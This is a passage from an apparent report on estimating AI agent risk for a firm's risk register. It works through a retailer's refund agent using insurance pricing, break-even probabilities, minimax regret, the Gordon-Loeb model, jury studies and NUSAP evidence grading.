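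Insurers would estimate severity from their own claims and from similar losses that did not involve AI, and would have testers attack the system to find how bad an incident could get.

Probability is the chance of failure per unit of use. Insurers normally estimate it from claims history, but AI insurers have little, so Trout and colleagues would use test scores instead. Testers run the customer's system through simulated versions of its normal work and count the failures. The scores describe the customer's current system, while an industry average would mix well-protected agents with poorly protected ones and soon go out of date. But an insurer's tests would be no better than the retailer's at measuring rare failures, and the insurer would need the same 159 million conversations without a failure to support the register's 3.7%.

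Insurers usually estimate exposure from a customer's revenue or size, which doesn't distinguish a firm with one internal chatbot from one with many agents. Trout and colleagues prefer to measure the number of requests to the model or the amount of text it processes, perhaps with data from the model's supplier.

Multiplying these three terms gives the expected annual loss, which the other terms adjust. The system term depends on the agent's design and safeguards. For example, defences against malicious instructions that strictly separate the user's commands from the data the agent reads deserve a larger discount than filters that a clever attacker can evade. The sector term would make an agent in financial services more expensive to insure than the same agent managing a shop's stock. The accumulation term adds a charge for the chance that many customers suffer losses together, and Trout and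 colleagues consider it the most uncertain term. Dividing by one minus the profit margin leaves the insurer its profit. The formula has no separate term for commissions and staff, so the margin would have to pay for those too.

Suppose an insurer accepts the register's $155,400 as the expected loss. It multiplies this by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.2 for the sector and 1.5 for accumulation, then adds a margin equal to 10% of the premium. The premium is about $249,000. Another insurer could expect a loss of only $77,700, multiply by 3 for accumulation, keep everything else the same and arrive at the same premium. The retailer sees only the $249,000, so it can't tell which expected loss the insurer used.

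### Why a premium is not an expected loss

A policy's limit can make its premium much lower than the customer's expected loss. Suppose refund episodes cost $4.2 million on average but vary widely, following the lognormal distribution with a σ of 2 from the simulation of yearly losses. With a limit of $1 million per episode, the insurer would pay about $569,000 per episode on average. At 0.037 episodes a year, that comes to $21,000 a year, or 14% of the retailer's expected annual loss. If the retailer used this policy's price as the loss estimate in its register, the estimate would leave out most of the tail.

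Exclusions lower the premium in the same way. More than half of the $4.2 million was for lost business and reputation, which a policy that pays only for legal claims would not cover.

Insurers charge more to cover uncertainty and the extra capital they need when losses vary more, even if the average loss stays the same. A customer with good safeguards may also pay more to cover careless customers' losses if the insurer can't tell them apart.

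Competition can push prices below what the risk justifies. In cyber insurance, a market decades older than AI insurance, insurers compare themselves by loss ratio, which is claims and defence costs as a share of premiums. Trout and colleagues compared the loss ratios of the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups. The gap between the best and worst quarter of groups was 53 percentage points in 2019 and 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks were surging. Chance and insurers' choice of customers explain some of this, but with gaps this large, a cyber premium was a poor guide to the claims that would follow.

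The insurer can also correct its mistakes quickly. Most policies last a year, and at renewal the insurer can raise the price, add an exclusion or decline to renew. Cyber insurers raised premiums sharply after the ransomware surge. An insurer can therefore sell cover at a price it doubts, as long as it can survive one bad year. The retailer, by contrast, may be choosing a safeguard that it will use for five years.

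### What a firm can learn from an insurer's answer

A quotation does give the retailer one exact number, the price of insuring a defined part of its loss. Quotations from several insurers for identical terms are more useful. If they range from $40,000 to $200,000, the insurers probably disagree about the risk, and a single figure in the register would hide that disagreement.

Insurance prices for different limits indicate how likely insurers think large losses are. Suppose an insurer charges $60,000 for cover up to $1 million and $110,000 for cover up to $5 million, so the extra $4 million of cover costs $50,000. If the insurer doesn't expect to lose money on the extra cover, it must think the yearly chance of a covered loss of $5 million or more is at most 1.25%, because 1.25% of $4 million is $50,000. The insurer may be wrong or may be underpricing to win business, but the retailer gets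 a rough ceiling on that chance from someone with money at stake.

A refusal is harder to interpret. The insurer may think the agent is dangerous, or it may lack data, fear a change in the law or already cover too many users of the same model. An exclusion that the insurer applies to every customer is no evidence about the retailer's agent. The retailer can learn more from a refusal if the insurer covers similar firms and can name the control that the retailer lacks. CSIS reports that underwriters at Beazley now ask set questions about AI governance before offering cover. Answering such questions could help the retailer even if it never buys a policy.

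A discount's value as evidence depends on what it was based on. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, US insurers and anaesthetists began pooling claims records to find out what was harming patients. Trout and colleagues report that doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15% to 25% less, and that deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Those discounts were based on claims, but AI insurers have few claims to study, so they base discounts for safeguards mostly on tests and judgement.

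Evidence from cyber insurance, where discounts reach 25%, is mixed on whether insurers' requirements reduce losses. In a 2025 study summarised by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers' security requirements were shallow and unevenly enforced. Trout and colleagues cite a German survey in which losses rose by about 70% over four years at insured firms and by about 250% across the economy. Firms that buy insurance may already be more careful, so the survey doesn't show that insurers' requirements caused the slower rise.

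A discount also leaves out the losses that the customer still bears. If the retailer's premium is $60,000 and staff checks on unusual refunds earn 15% off, the retailer saves $9,000, far less than the $120,000 that the checks cost. But the checks would also prevent losses that exceed the policy's limit or that the policy excludes, so the $9,000 is only part of their benefit.

### When many customers fail together

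Insurance works best when customers have their losses at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms for up to $1 million each, and each firm has a 1% chance a year of claiming the full amount. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the chance of it paying more than $21 million in a year is below 1 in 1,000. But suppose 300 of the firms use the same model, and all of their risk comes from a fault that would hit them together. The expected payment is still $10 million a year, but the insurer now has about a 1 in 100 chance each year of owing at least $300 million.

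Insurers call this accumulation. The mechanisms that RAND identifies include:

- attacks that work on many AI systems at once
- dependence on the same model, supplier or cloud company
- AI that makes ordinary cyberattacks faster or more effective
- a court ruling or enforcement action that makes a common practice unlawful

The last of these can affect firms that share no technology, and the claims may take years to arrive. Trout and colleagues recall that US liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because courts changed the law in ways insurers hadn't predicted.

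CyberCube models cyber losses for insurers. Its *AI Catastrophe Risk* sorts AI-driven losses into six "event families" that span cyber, general liability, professional liability and directors' policies. An insurer that adds up its exposure separately for each type of policy could underestimate how much it would owe after a single event.

According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for over 80% of deployments. These systems would not necessarily all fail together, because each supplier offers several models with different weaknesses and most developers keep a backup from another supplier. Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk, where one failure leads to many claims, is still low or manageable through exclusions, but they expect it to grow quickly as firms depend more on these suppliers.

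Accumulation is another reason for the retailer to distrust the premium as an estimate of its own losses. A fault that also hits 299 other firms is much worse for the insurer than one that hits only the retailer, but the retailer's loss may be the same. Any extra premium the insurer charges for accumulation mostly reflects its other customers. An insurer may instead exclude the shared risk, as Trout and colleagues recommend for model-supplier failures that insurers can't currently cover. The retailer's policy on its refund agent might then pay nothing when the supplier's model is at fault.

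### Billions in cover by 2030?

Trout and colleagues believe that by 2030 large companies could buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents, with several insurers each taking a layer, but only if insurers pool incident data and build common standards. They expect competition to prevent that cooperation by default.

CSIS puts the highest limits of today's specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer, so reaching even $1 billion in about four years would take a twentyfold rise. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to become a mainstream product, and Schwarcz and Wolff argue that even then it did little to make customers safer.

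Demand is uncertain too. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 business customers in six countries, over 90% wanted cover for generative AI, and more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. The Association calls this willingness surprisingly high and advises caution. Neil Kessler, head of the insurance wholesaler CRC Specialty, is less hopeful. He thinks businesses recognise the risk but will be harder to persuade when discussing budgets (Snape, 2026, *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*).

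The Association also cites a Deloitte forecast of $4.7 billion for the whole AI insurance market in 2032. If that figure is annual premiums, five $1 billion claims would exceed a full year's premiums. A few very large companies may well get such cover by 2030, but it is unlikely to be common. The limit will reflect how much capital insurers are willing to risk, so a firm won't be able to infer from it how often AI failures occur.

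### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for disasters above about $50 billion, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government have insurers estimate the cost of such events anyway, as it already does for terrorism.

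After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress required certain insurers to offer terrorism cover and promised that the government would pay most of the losses above a threshold. Since 2016 the Treasury has also run an annual "data call", which describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers to work out what they and the government would owe. All but small insurers have had to take part since 2017. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion.

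Carpenter and colleagues argue that insurers already know how to estimate much of the damage an AI disaster could do, because an epidemic or a cloud outage does similar harm whatever caused it. This is their response to the objection that AI disasters could be far larger and less predictable than a plane crash. They also point out that people considered terrorism uninsurable in 2001, and that the terrorism insurance programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

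In the exercise, insurers would estimate how much a given disaster would cost if it happened, but not how likely it was. The results could help a government decide how large a disaster fund to hold, but they couldn't supply an expected annual loss. Carpenter and colleagues expect the estimates to be more reliable because nearly all insurers would take part. That would remove some individual errors, but insurers that rely on the same commercial model would share its mistakes, and those mistakes would rarely be discovered because few of the scenarios will ever happen.

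The growth of terrorism insurance is also weaker support than it looks, because insurers had to offer the cover and the government took on the worst losses. Both rules were in force for more than a decade before the first data call. The proposal is still worth trying at this price, if only because it would force insurers to decide whether policies that don't mention AI cover an AI disaster.

Similarly, the retailer and its broker could describe a weekend when a fault in the supplier's model makes the agent approve every refund request, and ask each of the retailer's insurers to state in writing whether its policy would pay, and how much.

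## Deciding on safety spending when the probability is unknown

When the retailer refused, it also assumed that it knew what the safeguard would do and that expected loss was the right test. It wrote in its register that staff checks on unusual refunds would cut the likelihood of an episode by 60%, but gave no source for that number.

### Whether a safeguard prevents losses

Developers usually test a safeguard by counting failures with and without it, but losses may not fall as much as failures do. Suppose the refund agent makes 1,000 overpayments of $40 and pays $900,000 to one thief. A filter that stops 950 of the overpayments but not the payment to the thief prevents about 95% of the failures and 4% of the losses.

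There is little evidence on losses themselves. Xu and colleagues took the records of 1,000 tasks by coding agents and modelled what would have happened if someone had reviewed or blocked the riskiest actions. In the model, the average loss in the worst 5% of tasks fell by 72%, to $3,100, and reviewers had to look at only 19% of the tasks. But Xu and colleagues assumed both the losses and the share of each loss that a control prevents, so their result is better evidence about which tasks to review than about how much money reviews save. Nobody can yet check the savings against settled claims, and the same is true of insurers' discounts for safeguards.

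The retailer can measure part of the effect itself. It could randomly assign half its customers to have their unusual refunds checked, then audit a sample of conversations from both groups. It should assign customers, not conversations, because a thief whose refund was stopped could otherwise keep trying until a request went unchecked. The auditors shouldn't know which group a conversation came from.

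If 0.4% of unchecked conversations lead to an improper refund and the checks prevent about 60% of these, the audit might give these results:

| Conversations audited per group | Improper refunds without checks | Improper refunds with checks | 95% range for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 12 | 5 | From an 18% rise to an 85% cut |
| 30,000 | 120 | 48 | A cut of 44% to 71% |

The smaller audit can't even establish that the checks help. The larger one takes 1,000 hours at one minute per conversation, but the retailer can save most of that time by auditing only conversations that ended in a refund.

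If the retailer can't randomise, it can introduce the checks one country at a time and compare countries with and without them in the same month. Comparing this year with last year gives weaker evidence, because the model, the customers and the thieves may all have changed.

None of these comparisons can measure the effect on a $4.2 million episode, because such episodes are too rare. The retailer can instead plant faults and count how many the staff catch. If they catch 30 of 50 fake improper refunds, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 74%. Real thieves may disguise their requests better than the testers do, so the rate for real thefts could be lower.

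Planting faults can also show whether the checks make episodes less severe, an effect the register leaves out. If the checks let staff notice a fault after four hours instead of two days, the potential refunds would fall from about $1.1 million to about $92,000. If the checks halved the mean cost of an episode as well as cutting its likelihood by 60%, they would remove 80% of the expected loss, or $124,320 a year. They would then pay for themselves even at the register's 3.7% probability.

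### The 37% rule

The best-known formula for security spending comes from two accounting researchers, Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They consider a firm protecting one set of information. Let *L* be the chance of an attack multiplied by the loss if it succeeds, and *v* the chance that an attack succeeds without further spending. If the firm spends *z*, that chance falls to *S*(*z*, *v*). The net benefit is

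[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*.

The firm should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar helps less than the one before. In one of their examples, *L* is $400,000 and, without further spending, every attack succeeds. The first $100,000 halves the expected loss, which saves $200,000. A second $100,000 would save only another $67,000. The best amount is $100,000, or 25% of the original expected loss.

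"The Economics of Information Security Investment" proves that the best amount to spend is never more than 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37%, when the chance that an attack succeeds follows either of two families of curves, *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β or *v*^(α*z* + 1). Here *v* is the chance with no added spending, *z* is the amount spent, and α and β describe how well spending works. With the second family, a firm should sometimes spend nothing on its most vulnerable information because protecting it costs too much.

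The retailer's expected loss is $155,400, so the rule would cap its spending at about $57,000 and exclude the $120,000 checks. But the rule assumes that a firm can buy protection a dollar at a time, with no fixed cost, whereas the retailer has been offered one safeguard at one price. If the checks removed 90% of the expected loss, they would save $139,860 and be worth buying, even though they cost 77% of the expected loss.

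The 37% also depends on the chosen curves. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed examples that meet all the model's conditions but have optimal spending close to 50% of the expected loss. Dropping one technical condition raises this to nearly 100%. Willemson also sees no reason to think either of the original families of curves describes a real safeguard.

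Even a correct percentage is of little use without the expected loss. With a likelihood of 1% to 10% and a cost of $1 million to $10 million, the retailer's cap could be anywhere from $3,700 to $368,000. Gordon and Loeb say there is "no simple procedure" for finding the probabilities. Their model is more useful for its general advice, which is to consider how much a safeguard reduces the expected loss rather than how large the loss was initially.

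### Break-even analysis

A firm that can't estimate a probability can work out how high it would have to be for the safeguard to pay. With the letters used earlier for the safeguard's yearly cost (*c*), the share of the loss it removes (*r*) and the mean cost of an incident (*s*), the break-even probability is

*c* / (*r* × *s*).

For the retailer this is $120,000 / (0.6 × $4.2 million), or about 4.8% a year. The table shows how it changes with the other two inputs.

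| Cost of an episode | Checks remove 30% | Checks remove 60% | Checks remove 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 40% | 20% | 13% |
| $4.2 million | 9.5% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| $10 million | 4% | 2% | 1.3% |
| $40 million | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The retailer's refusal therefore depended on telling 3.7% from 4.8%, which would reliably take more than 2,000 years of records from comparable systems. If an episode could cost $40 million, the checks would be worth their cost at any likelihood above 0.5%, and few people who know the system would be confident that the true figure is lower. If the retailer could keep the full cost of an episode below $1 million, it could refuse the checks with more confidence, because the likelihood would have to be at least 20% for them to be worth their cost.

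Break-even analysis works best when the answer is far from anything plausible. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, applied it to the rise in US domestic security spending after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which they put at $75 billion a year. They assumed that earlier measures and a more watchful public had already halved the risk, and that the new spending removed a further 45 percentage points. Dividing $75 billion by 0.45 and by the loss from one attack gives the number of attacks that would have to occur each year, without the new spending, for it to pay:

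| Loss from one attack | Comparable event | Attacks needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | High estimate for a small attack | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion | London bombings of 2005 (upper estimate) | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | September 11 | About one a year |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear bomb in central New York | One in 30 years |

Nobody needs a precise forecast to doubt that the United States would suffer more than four successful attacks a day without the spending. The 45% risk reduction is a guess, but even if the spending had removed all the risk, it would have had to prevent 750 small attacks a year to break even. The Cato Institute (2022) reports a similar calculation in which domestic counter-terrorism spending would have to prevent about 4,800 deaths a year, with each life valued at $15 million. Islamist, far-right and racist terrorists together had killed about a dozen people a year.

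The nuclear row is less conclusive, because informed people could disagree about whether such an attack would happen once in 30 years. Mueller and Stewart argue that anyone worried about it should pay for measures specifically against nuclear terrorism rather than for general protection. Similarly, a retailer worried about a $40 million AI failure should look for a safeguard against that failure, such as a payment limit, before it pays for checks on every unusual refund.

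US regulators also use the method. Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's guidance on analysing proposed regulations, recommends it under the name "threshold analysis" when an agency can't put a number on some benefits. The government later rescinded its 2023 revision of the circular, as Robinson notes in *Guidance is not enough*, but the 2003 version already included this advice.

### Does it only move the guess?

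Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, wants agencies to use break-even analysis in most cases where they can't quantify everything. He thinks it helps most when an agency can at least put an upper or lower bound on the benefits. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, doubts that setting bounds is much easier than estimating the risk itself. The ignorance and biases that prevent a good estimate can also distort the bounds. Agencies failed to foresee that terrorists would use airliners as weapons or that a tsunami could cause a nuclear meltdown, so their ranges may leave out the worst outcomes.

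Farber also warns against asking only whether the risk is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point. Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 90% chance that the likelihood of an episode is 1%, and a 10% chance that thieves have found a trick that raises it to 50%. The likelihood is then probably far below the break-even point of 4.8%, but its average is 5.9%, so the checks are worth buying.

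Someone still has to judge the probability, as the objection says, but it is easier to judge whether it is above or below the break-even probability than to estimate an exact figure. A register entry of 3.7% may not show colleagues how close the decision was. If the manager instead writes "worth buying above 4.8%", they can see how close it is and which number to challenge. Break-even analysis can't settle a close case, but it does show managers that the case is close.

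### When another test is worth its price

In a close case, the retailer can try to learn more before it decides. Information is worth paying for only if some possible result would change the decision, so the retailer can set an upper limit on its value.

Suppose the retailer considers two likelihoods equally plausible, 1% and 10%. The checks cost $120,000. At 10%, they save $252,000, a net gain of $132,000. At 1%, they save $25,200, a net loss of $94,800. Buying the checks without learning more therefore gains $18,600 on average. If the retailer could learn the true likelihood first, it would buy the checks only at 10% and gain $66,000 on average. Perfect information is worth the difference between these averages, $47,400.

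A test that gave the right answer 80% of the time, whether the true likelihood was 1% or 10% a year, would be worth about $24,700. The retailer could reasonably pay $15,000 for a week of attacks by skilled testers if it thought they would be that reliable. It should not spend $300,000 on 6 million simulated conversations, because even perfect information would be worth at most $237,000 if the decision stood for five years, and finding no failures in those conversations couldn't distinguish 1% a year from 10%.

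This calculation also uses probabilities, since the retailer had to treat the two likelihoods as equally plausible. Other weights would change the value, but none could raise it above $132,000 a year, the larger of the two possible mistakes.

A company can also test some safeguards before committing to the full expense. The checks are mostly staff time, so the retailer could pay $30,000 for three months of them, measure how many improper refunds they stop, and then decide whether to pay for the rest of the year. It couldn't do this with a safeguard that required rebuilding its payment system.

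### Choosing without probabilities

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is a rule for choosing without weighting the possibilities. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have in the same circumstances. The rule is to pick the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| | Cost if likelihood is 1% | Cost if likelihood is 10% | Regret at 1% | Regret at 10% | Largest regret |
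|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the checks | $42,000 | $420,000 | $0 | $132,000 | $132,000 |
| Buy the checks | $136,800 | $288,000 | $94,800 | $0 | $94,800 |

The costs include the expected loss and the price of the checks. The retailer should buy the checks, because buying them unnecessarily is a smaller mistake than wrongly refusing them.

The answer depends on the ends of the range, which are the hardest part to judge. If the highest plausible likelihood were 8% instead of 10%, the largest regret from refusing would fall to $81,600 and the rule would favour refusal. For a choice like this one, minimax regret gives the same answer as assuming that the likelihood is at the midpoint of the range, so the rule implicitly relies on a point estimate. The midpoint of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, which is above the break-even point, while the midpoint of 1% and 8% is 4.5%, which is below it.

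Adding an option that nobody would choose can also reverse the answer. Suppose the retailer could save $50,000 a year by dropping an existing audit. This does no harm if the likelihood is 1%, but doubles the likelihood to 20% if it is 10%. The largest regret from dropping the audit is $502,000, so the retailer would not choose it under the rule. But it is the best option if the likelihood is 1%, so it adds $50,000 to the regret of the other options in that case. The largest regret from buying the checks rises to $144,800, while the largest from refusing them is still $132,000. Under the rule, the retailer should now refuse the checks, although it has learned nothing new about them.

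Minimax regret is therefore a poor rule to follow automatically. The table of regrets is still useful because it makes managers compare the cost of an unnecessary safeguard with the loss from a missing one.

### Losses that a firm can't survive

A 50% annual chance of losing $400,000 and a 0.5% annual chance of losing $40 million have the same expected loss of $200,000 a year. A company with $20 million in assets can recover from the smaller loss, but the larger one would bankrupt it. Over 20 years, the chance of the larger loss happening at least once is about 10%. The company may sensibly pay well over $200,000 a year to remove that risk. Gordon and Loeb exclude such losses from their model and note that a firm that dislikes risk should spend more on security than their formula suggests.

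Limited liability pushes owners the other way. Shareholders can lose what they invested but usually don't have to pay a bankrupt company's remaining debts. If the company causes $40 million of harm, its owners lose $20 million and the victims or other creditors bear the rest. A $100,000 safeguard that removed 60% of this risk would prevent $120,000 of expected harm a year but save the owners only $60,000, so owners who looked only at their own expected loss would refuse it.

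Even a firm that is far from bankruptcy can leave other people's losses out of its calculation. Farrow (2016) points out in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* that the loss in that model is the firm's own. Suppose a faulty hiring tool costs 2,000 rejected applicants $5,000 each, but few of them learn why they were rejected and the employer pays only $500,000 in settlements. A $120,000 safeguard that cuts the likelihood of this failure by 60% breaks even at a probability of 40% if the employer counts only its own loss, and at 2% if it counts the applicants' $10 million. The employer can't determine which loss to count by collecting more data on the tool.

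Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing lives for corporate and governmental risk decisions*, describes how Ford decided whether to pay to move the fuel tank of its Pinto, which could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Ford valued each death at $200,000, the average court award at the time. It concluded that the $137.5 million cost of moving the tank exceeded the benefit, and left the tank where it was. A court award measures roughly what a death costs the company. US agencies instead use the value of a statistical life, which is based on how much people pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, or the extra wages they accept for small increases. The Department of Transportation's figure in 2015 was $9.2 million, far higher than Ford's even after adjusting for inflation.

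Break-even analysis would have helped General Motors (GM) decide what to do about a faulty ignition switch that could turn off a moving car. In 2007 GM estimated that a recall would cost about $100 million. If each life is valued at $9.2 million, preventing 11 deaths would have justified that cost. GM later attributed 124 deaths to the switch. Viscusi found no evidence that anyone at GM had estimated the recall's safety benefits.

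### Jurors who punished the calculation

A company may avoid such calculations because juries have punished companies for making them. The Pinto jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, though the judge later cut this to $3.5 million. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion against GM over burns in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because GM had compared the risk of fires with the cost of a design change.

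In *Corporate risk analysis*, Viscusi tested how a company's risk analysis affects punitive damages. He gave 489 people eligible for jury service an account of a car accident, varying whether the company had analysed the risk and how. Even a sound analysis did not make punitive damages less likely. Participants wanted to punish the company more when it used the higher value of life that government agencies use, so a company could be worse off for taking safety more seriously. Viscusi suggests that participants took the company's figure as a starting point and chose a larger sum to send it a message.

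Jurors also judge the decision after an accident has happened. They compare one person's death with the $11 it would have cost to change that person's car, whereas the company had compared the cost of changing every car with a small risk to each driver.

The participants responded to written cases, not real trials. In a second experiment, Viscusi (2002) found that awards varied with how the company's analysis was presented. Viscusi reports in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that state judges made fewer such errors. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, finds the result unsurprising after the controversy over the Pinto. Vidmar, in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticizes a wider body of such experiments, including Viscusi's, for "error and overreaching".

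The experiments give a company a reason not to write its analysis down, but leaving it unwritten can be more dangerous than the lawsuit. GM told staff not to use words such as "defect", "problem" and "safety" in documents, and an outside investigation described meetings where everyone nodded in agreement to a safety measure that nobody then carried out. Viscusi instead proposes barring plaintiffs from showing the jury a company's analysis if it used the government's value of a life and found that a safety feature's costs exceeded its benefits. This protection would remove the penalty for honest analysis, but it standardizes only the value of a life, so a company could still qualify with an unsupported probability like the retailer's 3.7%.

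### Fixed minimum standards

A firm can avoid many of these calculations by requiring certain safeguards whatever the estimated probability. For example, it could require every AI agent that can make payments to have a daily limit set outside the model, a log of its actions and an employee who can switch it off. A manager then couldn't remove the limit by lowering the estimated likelihood from 5% to 3.7%. These requirements can also protect people whose losses the firm wouldn't pay for, and reduce the chance of a loss the firm couldn't survive.

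Whether such a standard applies should depend on facts that anyone can check, such as how much an agent can pay out in a day or how many people its decisions affect. If it applies only to "high-likelihood" systems, people will still argue over the probability when deciding which systems it covers.

Fixed standards can be expensive. If the retailer had 40 agents and required the $120,000 checks for each, it would pay $4.8 million a year. If the checks were worthwhile for only ten, it would waste $3.6 million that might have paid for better safeguards elsewhere. Mueller and Stewart make the same complaint about counter-terrorism, arguing that money spent on airline security would have saved more lives if spent on seat belts and smoke alarms.

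Standards also become outdated. Farber says fixed regulatory requirements are uniform and give clear notice, but they also reduce innovation, lead to reliance on inferior technology and are expensive to keep up to date. These drawbacks matter more for AI, because a filter that worked on last year's model may be useless on this year's. A standard that specifies the result, such as "no agent can pay out more than $10,000 a day without a person's approval", will usually last longer than one that names a particular filter.

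The firm still has to weigh costs and benefits when it chooses the $10,000 figure, and it may choose badly. But it chooses once for all its agents, before any team has a launch date to meet. A team that wants an exception should need approval from someone who doesn't benefit from the launch.

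## Writing a register entry that the evidence supports

A firm can require a payment limit or calculate a break-even probability without knowing how likely a failure is. But its risk register still has a likelihood column, and the right entry depends on the evidence the firm could have about that failure.

### Three kinds of entry

| Kind | When to use it | What the entry gives | Example from the refund agent |
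|---|---|---|---|
| Logged | The failure is frequent and the firm records it | A rate with its range | Small overpayments |
| Tested | The failure is rare but staff can stage it | An upper bound and its assumptions | A refund above the agent's $100 limit |
| Scenario | The failure is new, or comes from something many firms share | A written scenario and no probability | A supplier's update that makes the agent approve bad claims |

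To classify a failure, the firm can start with its own records. If they contain at least ten cases from the current version of the system, and include how much use those cases came from, the firm knows the rate to within about a factor of two and can write a logged entry.

A firm with fewer cases can work out how many tests it would need to run without a failure. By the rule of three, this is three divided by the failure rate at which the firm would change its decision. A tested entry is suitable if the firm can run that many tests, can recognise the failure when it happens, and has reason to think the tests include whatever would cause it. Otherwise the firm should write a scenario.

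The retailer would act if more than one in 1,000 attempts to get past the $100 limit succeeded, so it needs 3,000 attempts without a success. A script can make those attempts, but the retailer can't test an update that its supplier hasn't written yet. Gasiola and colleagues point out that many of the most serious AI harms, such as the use of AI to make a bioweapon, have never happened or are too rare to measure.

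The retailer's original row, "AI agent issues improper refunds", covered all three examples in the table. Splitting it reveals the cost of small overpayments. If an audit of 3,000 conversations finds 12 improper refunds averaging $40, small overpayments cost the retailer between $160,000 and $600,000 a year, more than the $155,400 that the register gave for everything.

In a scenario entry, the likelihood column should read "not estimated". Readers may mistake a blank for zero, and they disagree about what a word like "unlikely" means.

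### Writing the scenario

A scenario needs a cause, a path from the cause to the loss, and a worst credible cost. The retailer's scenario might begin on a Friday evening, when the supplier updates its model and the agent stops checking the courier's records when a customer claims that a parcel never arrived. Customers share the trick online, traffic doubles, and nobody looks at the refund totals until Sunday evening.

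Each step suggests a safeguard. The retailer could delay updates until Monday, make the payment system check the courier's records itself, or set an alarm on refund totals.

The worst credible cost is the highest cost that the firm can trace to stated limits and assumptions. The $100 limit keeps refunds over two days to about $1.1 million, or $2.2 million if traffic doubled. The finance team's estimate for investigation, legal costs and fines adds $800,000. Lost customers could cost between nothing and $5 million, twice the team's original guess for lost business and reputation. The episode would therefore cost between $1.9 million and $8 million.

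Deciding which scenarios are credible is a judgement, so the retailer should also record the ones it left out. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined the argument for a Swiss radioactive waste store, in which a panel of experts had chosen the scenarios. They thought the argument should have mentioned some of the scenarios the panel rejected and explained why. The retailer might note that it left out a tenfold rise in traffic because its website would fail first.

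### Grading the evidence

The $1.1 million comes from a limit and a count of conversations, and the $5 million is a guess, but they look alike on the page. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed a notation called NUSAP to show such differences. It gives each figure a numeral, a unit, a spread (how far the value could vary), an assessment of its reliability, and a pedigree (a set of scores for how it was produced).

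*Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research* (Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1992) explains why spread and reliability should be recorded separately. A marksman with a faulty sight can put every shot close together and still miss the bullseye. The paper applies its new notation to a study of Louisiana wetlands that had valued shrimp production at $10.85 an acre per year. There, the figure became about $10, with a spread of 10% either way and a grade of 0.7 out of 1.

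The study's subtotal of about $170 an acre left out the value of keeping wetlands for future use or for their own sake, because the study had only question marks for it. Costanza and colleagues entered a rough $500 for that value, with a spread of 50% and a grade of only 0.2, and the total rose to about $700. The retailer should likewise enter its guess about lost customers with a low grade instead of leaving it out.

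The firm has less reason to enter a guess for the likelihood, though the same argument seems to apply, because it can use the break-even probability instead. It has no such substitute for the cost. Someone can also easily multiply a guessed likelihood by the cost and report the result to senior managers without the likelihood's grade.

The Dutch government's environmental assessment agency has adopted NUSAP in its guidance on uncertainty, according to *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012). A guide from the agency, PBL, includes four pedigree criteria for emissions data that also suit AI risks. Each has a score from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong). The retailer might score its figures like this:

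| Figure | Measures the right thing | Direct data | Sound method | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds possible in two days | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Share of planted refunds that staff catch | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Cost of lost customers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The old likelihood of 3.7% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The catch rate gets 2 for measuring the right thing because testers plant the refunds and real thieves may hide theirs better.

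Costanza and colleagues average the scores to get a grade, but the scores are ranks, and averaging ranks has the same fault as adding them in a risk matrix. They themselves call the grade a suggestive index and "not a measured quantity". A register can avoid the problem by listing the scores separately. Their rule for multiplication, which gives a product the lowest grade among its factors, is more useful. Under that rule, the $155,400 can get no higher grade than the 3.7% used to calculate it.

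PBL also recommends comparing each figure's scores with its effect on the result. A figure with low scores can be left as it is if it hardly changes the result. The cost of lost customers has low scores and a large effect on the break-even probability, so the retailer should improve that figure first. If several people score it and disagree, PBL would show the highest and lowest scores instead of an average.

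### When to reopen an entry or switch the system off

An entry describes one version of a system, but suppliers may update a model without notice, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. The retailer can run the same 200 refund requests every night and look for changes in the answers.

A yearly review is too slow. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, which would make it eight times as long after a year. The retailer could reopen the entry whenever one of these things happens:

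- the supplier changes the model, or staff change its instructions or limits
- staff stop a large improper refund just before payment
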